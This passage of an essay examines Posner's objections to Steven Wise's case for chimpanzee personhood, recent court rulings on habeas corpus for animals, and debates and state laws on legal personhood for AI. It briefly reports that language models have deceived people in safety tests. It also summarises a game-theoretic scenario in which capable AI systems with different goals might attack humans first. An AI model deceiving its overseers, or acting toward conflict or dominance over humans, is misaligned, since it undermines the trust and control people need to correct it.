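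The comparison is also doubtful because the lawyers who fought segregation began with a constitutional promise of equal protection that already covered their clients, and with a doctrine that required separate facilities to be equal. In each early victory, a court held a state to a rule the state claimed to be following. No such rule covers chimpanzees. They must become legal persons before a court can consider whether anyone has treated them unequally, so the first step in Wise's series is also the largest.

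The comparison with *Brown* does help Wise in one respect. Black citizens in the South went to court partly because officials kept most of them from voting, and animals will never be able to vote. A common defence of judicial power is that it protects those whom elected politicians can safely ignore. But legislatures still passed animal cruelty laws, because enough humans cared. In his replies on Famous Trials, Wise does not defend the comparison with *Brown*. He argues more broadly that only rights protect anyone's most basic interests.

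### Cruelty laws and ownership

Posner thought broader and better-enforced cruelty laws "possibly more efficacious" than what he called rights-mongering. He noted that people can agree that gratuitous cruelty is bad without help from philosophers. If we sympathise with chimpanzees, we can forbid people to treat them cruelly.

The history of cruelty laws gives Posner some support. As his review recounts, the common law did not protect animals' welfare until legislatures began to forbid cruelty at the end of the eighteenth century. The early statutes had many loopholes and covered little beyond blatant sadism, but they were still a dramatic change. Posner suggested that an urban middle class disgusted by casual cruelty had brought it about, and he criticised Wise for not asking where these laws came from.

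His other suggestion was to rely on property, because people tend to look after what they own. If nobody owns a wild animal, a hunter who spares it may only be leaving it for the next hunter. An owner who lets an animal die loses its value, and so has a reason to feed it, guard it and pay for a vet. Epstein developed the point with pets. Animals in the wild face hunger, injury, disease and attack, while many owned animals have food, shelter and medical care. He thought it better to be a sick cat in a middle-class American home than a sick peasant in a poor country.

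But an owner's care depends on why the owner keeps the animal. A family wants its cat alive and well. The researchers who held Jerom wanted a chimpanzee infected with HIV, and a farmer with thousands of chickens may find it cheaper to lose one than to treat it. Tommy and Kiko, from the New York cases, had owners too. *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (Fahey, 2026) describes Tommy living in a small cage on a used trailer lot and Kiko in a cage in a cement storefront in Niagara Falls.

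Wise compared Epstein's argument to the claim, once common among defenders of slavery, that enslaved people were happy. He also cited a Los Angeles judge who heard evidence in 2012 about the elephants in the city's zoo. A senior keeper had testified that the elephants were content, but the judge called this a fantasy and wrote, "Captivity is a terrible existence for any intelligent self-aware species."

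Wise invited anyone who thinks animals need no protection beyond cruelty laws to give up all their own rights and live under "human welfare statutes". They would then depend on prosecutors, as animals do, and even a conviction would bring them no remedy. The Los Angeles case later illustrated this problem. The judge had ordered modest improvements for the elephants, but in 2017 the California Supreme Court overturned the order because a taxpayer may not use a civil suit to enforce a criminal law against cruelty.

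This is Wise's strongest reply in this part of the exchange, but it doesn't fully justify personhood. A legislature could let private citizens sue to enforce a cruelty statute, as many environmental laws already allow, while animals remained legal things. What the laws prohibit also matters. Fahey notes that the petitions for the chimpanzees Tommy and Kiko alleged no breach of a cruelty statute. Their lawyers objected to the confinement itself, so full enforcement of existing law might have left both animals where they were.

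Events since 2000 have given Posner better evidence than he had when he wrote. In 2015 the US Fish and Wildlife Service listed captive chimpanzees as endangered, and the National Institutes of Health decided to retire its remaining research chimpanzees. These decisions largely ended the kind of experiment that killed Jerom, without any court having to declare a chimpanzee a legal person. Chimpanzees in roadside zoos gained much less. Wise also saw a role for regulators. In the 2004 book to which he and Posner both contributed, he urged them to forbid apparent cruelty without waiting for scientific proof that the animals suffer.

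### What the courts have said

No American high court has yet recognised an animal as a person for purposes of habeas corpus. The judges' reasons matter more here than the outcomes, because Posner predicted how a sensible judge would think about such a case.

The decision closest to Posner's reasoning concerned Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. In 2022 New York's highest court ruled against her by five votes to two. The majority held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of humans, but it also warned that a ruling for Happy would disrupt property rights, farming and medical research, and raise doubts about pets and service animals. It thought the legislature was better placed to weigh these consequences. The majority thus shared Posner's worries about where such a ruling would lead and about the competence of courts, and neither worry depends on a low view of elephants' intelligence.

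Most of the other courts have relied on the word "person", which Posner would have found a weak reason. The Colorado Supreme Court held that its habeas statute covers persons and that an elephant is not one. A Michigan appeals court held in 2025 that the common law limited personhood to humans and treated animals as property. Hiraoka's opinion in Hawaiʻi held that the plain meaning of the word excludes animals, and that the state's statute had replaced the common-law writ. The second holding is especially awkward for Wise's method, which depends on judges being free to revise judge-made law. Posner thought in 2017 that courts could give the word "sex" a meaning that the legislators who wrote it would have rejected, so he could hardly have treated the dictionary definition of "person" as decisive. He would have wanted to know what would happen if the word included elephants.

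Two of the three Hawaiʻi judges added a passage that sounds more like Posner. They said the project was free to ask the legislature to change the law. As proof that legislators could protect animals, they listed state statutes against cruelty, including one against confining a pet inhumanely. But they deferred because they thought the statute bound them, whereas Posner had doubts about what courts are able to work out. Neither Hawaiʻi opinion cites him.

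The bluntest ruling came from Pennsylvania in October 2026, in a case about five elephants belonging to the Pittsburgh zoo. The appeals court wrote in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh* (Kunselman, 2026) that "Chattels have no right to the Great Writ." A chattel is movable property, so this restates the rule that the project was challenging. The captain who held James Somerset had also relied on the law of property. The court adopted the opinion of the trial judge, Mary McGinley, who had given fuller reasons. She noted that Pennsylvania's general definition of "person" includes corporations and partnerships, but took "natural person" to mean a human being. She called elephants remarkable and the project's goal laudable, but said it was asking for "leaps" she could not make, and left the subject to the legislature. Posner's name does not appear in this ruling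 either, though McGinley's remark about leaps fits his point that judges move in small steps.

A few judges have disagreed. In 2018, New York's highest court declined to hear a further appeal for the chimpanzees Tommy and Kiko. Judge Eugene Fahey agreed with that outcome but doubted that the court had been right to turn them away earlier. A lower court had reasoned that chimpanzees cannot have rights because they cannot bear legal duties, an objection Posner did not make. Fahey answered that infants and comatose adults cannot bear duties either, yet anyone may seek a writ of habeas corpus for them. Much like Wise, he thought judges should ask whether a chimpanzee has a right to liberty, and that the answer depends on what chimpanzees are like.

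Fahey had retired by the time the court decided Happy's case, but two of his former colleagues dissented. Rowan Wilson argued that judges had already used the writ for people with few legal rights, such as slaves and married women, so the novelty of Happy's case was no reason to reject it. Jenny Rivera would have freed the elephant because of Happy's autonomy and living conditions.

In July 2026 the Michigan Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal on behalf of seven chimpanzees at a roadside zoo (Pluta, 2026, *MI Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in UP zoo*). The refusal was not a ruling on the merits, so it supports neither Posner nor Wise. Justice Elizabeth Welch would have taken the case. She pointed to scientific evidence that chimpanzees can "think, feel, love, grieve, and yearn" (Coleman, 2026, *Animal Rights Group Loses Michigan Supreme Court Bid to Free Chimpanzees From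 Zoo*).

In his October 2026 brief to the Hawaiʻi Supreme Court, Fahey writes that Mari and Vaigai deserve, at a minimum, an opportunity to be heard. This may be the best reply to Posner's demand for a map. A court could listen to the evidence, ask the zoo to justify itself and still rule for the zoo, and it would learn something about where animal rights might lead. Fahey relies on the philosopher Tom Regan, among others, and does not mention Posner. McGinley had rejected much the same idea in Pennsylvania. She saw no reason to put off the question of personhood until a full hearing, since only a person could bring the petition. If she is right, a court would have to decide whether Mari and Vaigai are persons before it could give them a hearing.

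Wise's many losses do not necessarily mean that he was wrong to go to court. In 2014 Dorf on Law argued that the suits were bound to fail because nearly all judges share society's prejudices about animals. It noted that Wise had made the same criticism of an earlier constitutional suit on behalf of captive orcas. Ten years later Dorf on Law conceded that Wise had been right to bring the cases, since even a lost case can move public opinion. That effect is plausible but hard to measure. The dissents in Happy's case and Welch's vote suggest that some judges now take the claim seriously, but the Pennsylvania court cancelled oral argument and decided its elephant case in four pages.

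In June 2026, the Hawaiʻi Supreme Court agreed to hear the argument (*Order Accepting Application for Writ of Certiorari*, 2026). The court heard it on 9 November, the day before Posner died, and had not published a decision by early December.

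## Posner's question about computers, and legal personhood for AI

Posner had one more objection to basing rights on mental ability. "What about computers?" he asked on page 531 of his review, in a passage that Famous Trials reprints. He wrote that someday, perhaps soon, computers would have as many "neurons" as chimpanzees have, "wired" in a similar way, and that they "may well be conscious". He thought this would be a problem for Wise's equality argument. Posner raised the question again in his 2004 chapter, this time against Singer as well.

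The question builds on a point Posner conceded earlier in the review, that a chimpanzee's cortex is less than a quarter the size of a human's but still has an enormous number of neurons, perhaps enough for consciousness. If the number of neurons is some evidence that an ape has a mind, it should also be some evidence that a machine with the same number and the same connections has one.

### The missing premise

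Posner didn't finish the argument. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. Individuals with similar cognitive capacities should have the same basic rights, whatever kind of thing they are.
2. A computer could have the cognitive capacities of a chimpanzee, including consciousness.
3. So if chimpanzees should have basic rights, such a computer should have them too.
4. It is absurd for a computer to have rights.
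5. So the principle in step 1 is wrong.

The reasoning is valid, and it attacks Wise's actual claim that autonomy is sufficient for basic rights. But Posner never stated or defended step 4. He relied on his readers to find the idea ridiculous.

That is risky, because ideas can stop sounding ridiculous. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter from his book *The Line* (2024), Boyle (2025) discusses Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), which warns that machines might evolve consciousness as animals had. Some readers think Butler was mocking the theory of evolution by showing that it would allow even machines to have minds. The most complex machines he knew were steam engines, looms and mechanical calculators. Boyle remarks that if Butler meant to mock the theory, "the reductio ad absurdum is no longer so absurdum".

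Philosophers who accept the same inference can also draw opposite lessons from it. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) combine the principle that beings with a human-level capacity for conscious deliberation deserve at least equal rights to humans with the prediction that AI systems will soon have that capacity. Both agree that radical conclusions follow, but one is tempted to accept that humanity doesn't deserve its usual priority, while the other would rather change any principle that leads to that conclusion. Their essay reviews three recent books, not Posner or Wise, but Wise faces the same choice over Posner's computer.

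### Accepting rights for computers

Wise could have said that a conscious computer with desires and a sense of self should have rights, since his principle allows it. In his reply on Famous Trials, he wrote that "Personhood is not connected to biology" and pointed to countries that have granted legal personhood to rivers, national parks, a religious idol and a religion's holy books. But he was explaining that the law can make anything a person, which doesn't establish whether it should make a machine one. The reply comes after Posner's computer passage and does not mention computers.

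Accepting the conclusion would have hurt Wise in court, because admitting that computers might be next would make granting rights to animals look like a much larger step. It is also unclear what bodily liberty would mean for a program, which has no body to confine. Its operators can pause it, copy it and restore it from a backup, and a judge would have to decide whether deleting one of a thousand identical copies harms anyone.

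Another difficulty is that sentient AIs could be created in huge numbers. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman 2026), which cites Wise's books and articles, describes a hypothetical programmer who creates billions of sentient beings with a few keystrokes. It would be an atrocity if they lived in servitude and suffering, but if they had the vote, they could swing elections for the companies or governments that controlled them. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants a moratorium on research that could produce sentient AI, which would avoid the dilemma.

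A few scholars accept the conclusion anyway. In *Insects, AI Systems, and the Future of Legal Personhood*, Sebo recommends "diving down the slippery slope headfirst". He discusses the Nonhuman Rights Project's cases for Tommy, Kiko and Happy, but bases his own argument on risk. He says that any reasonable basis for personhood, applied consistently, will include some nonhumans, and that people should take a realistic possibility of serious harm into account. He concludes that the law should treat insects and some future AI systems as persons. By one estimate he cites, a quintillion insects are alive at any time, about 120 million for each human.

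Sebo admits that his argument has few immediate practical implications, and that the law might never be able to give full and equal status to every being that deserves it. This is a serious problem for Wise, who wanted personhood to get individual chimpanzees out of their cages. It is hard to see how a status that every ant shared could be strong enough to do that.

### Adding a condition

Alternatively, Wise could have required something besides mental ability, such as sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. He had arguably required it already, since Scully's review in The Wilson Quarterly describes practical autonomy as "conscious desires" and an ability to pursue them. This condition would exclude a machine that merely behaves as if it wanted things. But Posner supposed that his computer was conscious, so the condition would exclude it only if it felt nothing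 good or bad. Wise would also have to explain why sentience isn't enough by itself. If it is enough, his case extends to farm animals.

Requiring biological life would exclude all computers, but it would weaken the rest of Wise's case. He had argued that judges should not deny a being rights merely because of its species, and denying rights because of what a being is made of looks much the same. A judge who accepts that rule without a further reason could just as well limit rights to humans.

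The further reason could be that only living tissue can produce consciousness. Wise could make that claim without contradicting himself, but nobody has shown that it is true. Boyle draws on Butler to argue that anyone who thinks human consciousness comes from physical processes in the brain will struggle to explain why other physical processes couldn't produce it. Frye (2017) concludes in *The Lion, the Bat & the Thermostat* that whether robots can have the rights of animals or persons probably depends on which theory of mind is true. On a dualist theory, for example, a robot would need a soul or some other mental substance. Few judges would want to choose between theories of mind in order to decide a petition.

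### Language models compared with chimpanzees

Posner imagined a computer with abilities and wiring like a chimpanzee's. Today's language models have many of those abilities, but they are not wired like a chimpanzee's brain.

Chimpanzees make tools and do simple arithmetic, while language models write software, do research-level mathematics and are fluent in language. The models have also deceived people in safety tests. They reply to distress with sympathy and can describe their own abilities, though people dispute whether they have any empathy or self-awareness.

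Language models are very unlike chimpanzees internally. A model's "neurons" are numbers that a computer multiplies and adds, in an arrangement that engineers chose because it predicts text well. The model has no body to keep alive and shares no ancestor with us.

This difference gives Wise a better answer than he could have had in 2000. When Lucy, the chimpanzee who learned sign language, hugged her tutor, an observer had reason to infer affection, because apes and humans have similar brains and a common evolutionary history. A language model has learned from human writing, so it would probably produce affectionate sentences whether or not it felt anything. The same behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of a mind in a language model than in an ape. Wise could keep practical autonomy as his only test and say that nobody has yet shown that a language model passes it.

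But this answer applies only to today's machines. It would leave Posner's question unanswered if engineers copied a chimpanzee's brain neuron by neuron. It also treats likeness to humans as important evidence, which some critics already disliked about Wise's scale.

Researchers who study uncertain cases often look for markers, features that go with sentience in humans, and treat each one they find in another being as evidence of sentience. Jonathan Birch and colleagues at the London School of Economics did this for octopuses, crabs and their relatives in 2021, and the British government extended its animal sentience law to these animals the next year. Birch argues for erring on the side of caution, because people tend to do terrible harm to sentient beings they assume feel nothing. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that caution can justify opposite policies. If fish may feel pain,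 a cautious government might ban some kinds of fishing, or it might wait for stronger evidence before restricting the people who fish. Courts would face the same problem with AI, since wrongly granting rights to billions of machines could also do great harm.

Language models are also a problem for Posner, because he trusted moral intuitions that no argument could change, and intuitions about machines are already changing. Boyle's introduction to *The Line* begins with Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who told the *Washington Post* in June 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. In *About the Book*, Boyle says that chatbots are not conscious and asks what will happen when claims like Lemoine's become more credible. If most people came to feel that switching off a chatbot was monstrous, Posner could not dismiss the feeling just because no theory supported it. He would have to show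 that it rested on a factual mistake or would lead to bad results.

### Arguments from consequences

Much of the case for AI personhood does not depend on consciousness. Liebman distinguishes an ethical case, based on what a sentient machine would deserve, from a pragmatic one, based on what would be useful. For instance, if an AI system acts in ways its makers did not intend and cannot explain, making the system itself liable might help its victims. But this could also shield the makers from liability, much as a corporation shields its shareholders.

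Liebman draws on the legal philosopher Visa Kurki, who treats personhood as a bundle of separate elements. Some are protections, such as a right to bodily integrity, and others are powers and burdens, such as making contracts and being liable for harm. Wise wanted protections for chimpanzees and no burdens, while pragmatic arguments for AI personhood often start with powers and burdens. One reason to be careful about imposing burdens without protections is *United States v. Amy* (1859), in which Chief Justice Roger Taney held that an enslaved woman was a "person" whom the law could punish for stealing mail, although she was also property.

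Joel Leibo and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, also treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can separate. They would let a society give an AI agent only those that solve a practical problem, such as having no one to sanction when the agent breaks a contract. They do not think society must first settle whether the agent is conscious.

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), argue that giving AI some rights would protect humans. They use game theory to describe a future in which humans and highly capable AI systems have different goals. Without law, each side has reason to attack first. If the AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue, both sides would gain from continued trade and have more to lose from a fight. The argument is ingenious, but it works only if AI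 systems trust human courts to enforce their rights and don't become so powerful that they no longer need the trade.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, reaches the opposite conclusion by a similar method. In a 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, he warned that AI systems will soon seem conscious. He expects many people to believe the illusion and campaign for AI rights and even citizenship, which he thinks would distract from the interests of humans and animals. He therefore wants companies to avoid building systems that seem conscious. Part of his case is factual, since he sees no evidence that current systems are conscious.

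All of these writers reason partly from consequences, as Posner thought judges should, though they may not have taken the method from him. Posner opposed personhood for chimpanzees because he expected the results to be bad or unpredictable, but someone who expected good results could use his pragmatic method to support personhood. Lawmakers long ago did something similar for corporations.

### What legislatures have done

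Idaho and Utah have answered Posner's question by statute. In 2022 Tammy Nichols, a Republican in the Idaho House, warned colleagues about an orangutan with legal rights, a tree that owned itself and a brothel staffed by robots. Her first bill denied personhood to "animals", a word that biologists also apply to humans. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) changed this to "nonhuman animals". The law denies personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", and Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* still listed it in 2026. It does not affect corporations and other bodies that Idaho law recognised as persons before July 2022.

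Utah followed in 2024 with *Legal personhood restricted*, a section of the Utah Code that forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise personhood in AI, nonhuman animals, plants, bodies of water, weather and several other things. The ban was still in the code in 2026. The influence of Wise's work is on record, because the sponsor, Walt Brooks, told a committee about a "beloved elephant in New York City" whom people were trying to make a person. He meant Happy, and the lawsuit on her behalf thus helped to bring about a law that also covers AI.

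Both laws list animals and AI together, but neither depends on what a chimpanzee or a computer can do. They fit Posner's view that the law does not grant basic rights according to mental ability. Utah's homicide law also fits this view because, as *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes, it counts an unborn child at any stage of development as a human being.

A 2023 North Dakota bill would originally have denied personhood to AI, animals, corporations and governmental entities, but legislators replaced the ban with a general definition of "person" before passing it. Florida's 2020 law stops local governments, but not the state, from giving rights to animals or other parts of nature.

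Some newer bills deal with AI alone. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them personhood and bar them from marrying or owning property. A Missouri bill from the same year, the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act, is similar. A legislature can decide what rights a machine has, but not whether it is sentient. If a sentient machine were ever built, such a law would rest on a factual error, and Posner thought that correcting errors of this kind should change people's minds.

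Posner trusted legislatures more than courts with questions like these. Liebman thinks the hearings in Idaho and Utah show why judges should not simply defer to legislatures, since the laws' sponsors relied on misinformation and misdescribed what the animal rights movement wants. This is a fair criticism of those two laws, but it is less convincing as a general argument for courts, because legislatures also passed the animal cruelty laws.

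### What is left for judges

The bans leave judges with several questions, including whether the bans are constitutional. In its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), the Nonhuman Rights Project, Wise's organisation, argues that Utah's ban violates the separation of powers by telling courts what to conclude in common-law cases. The complaint challenges the whole statute, although it describes the organisation as dedicated solely to rights for animals. If a court struck the statute down, Utah judges would be free to consider claims for AI as well.

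Judges may also have to decide how much protection amounts to personhood. The Utah Code (2024) defines personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or of another kind of person. The Nonhuman Rights Project reads the ban as covering every legal right, since in its view a single right is enough for personhood. A judge could instead take the definition to mean the whole set of rights and obligations, in which case the ban might still allow a narrow right. Animals in many states can already benefit from a trust, and Wise counted that as a right.

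Company law may produce a difficult case about AI personhood. The legal scholar Linda Halsey argued in 2024 that Idaho's ban conflicts with the personhood of companies that operate through AI. A company can own property and sue even if software makes all its decisions, so a judge might have to decide whether the person in court is the company or the AI. The bans also don't settle who should pay when an AI system causes harm that its maker could not have foreseen. In states without such laws, judges can still hear a claim that an AI system is a person, though no American court has accepted one.
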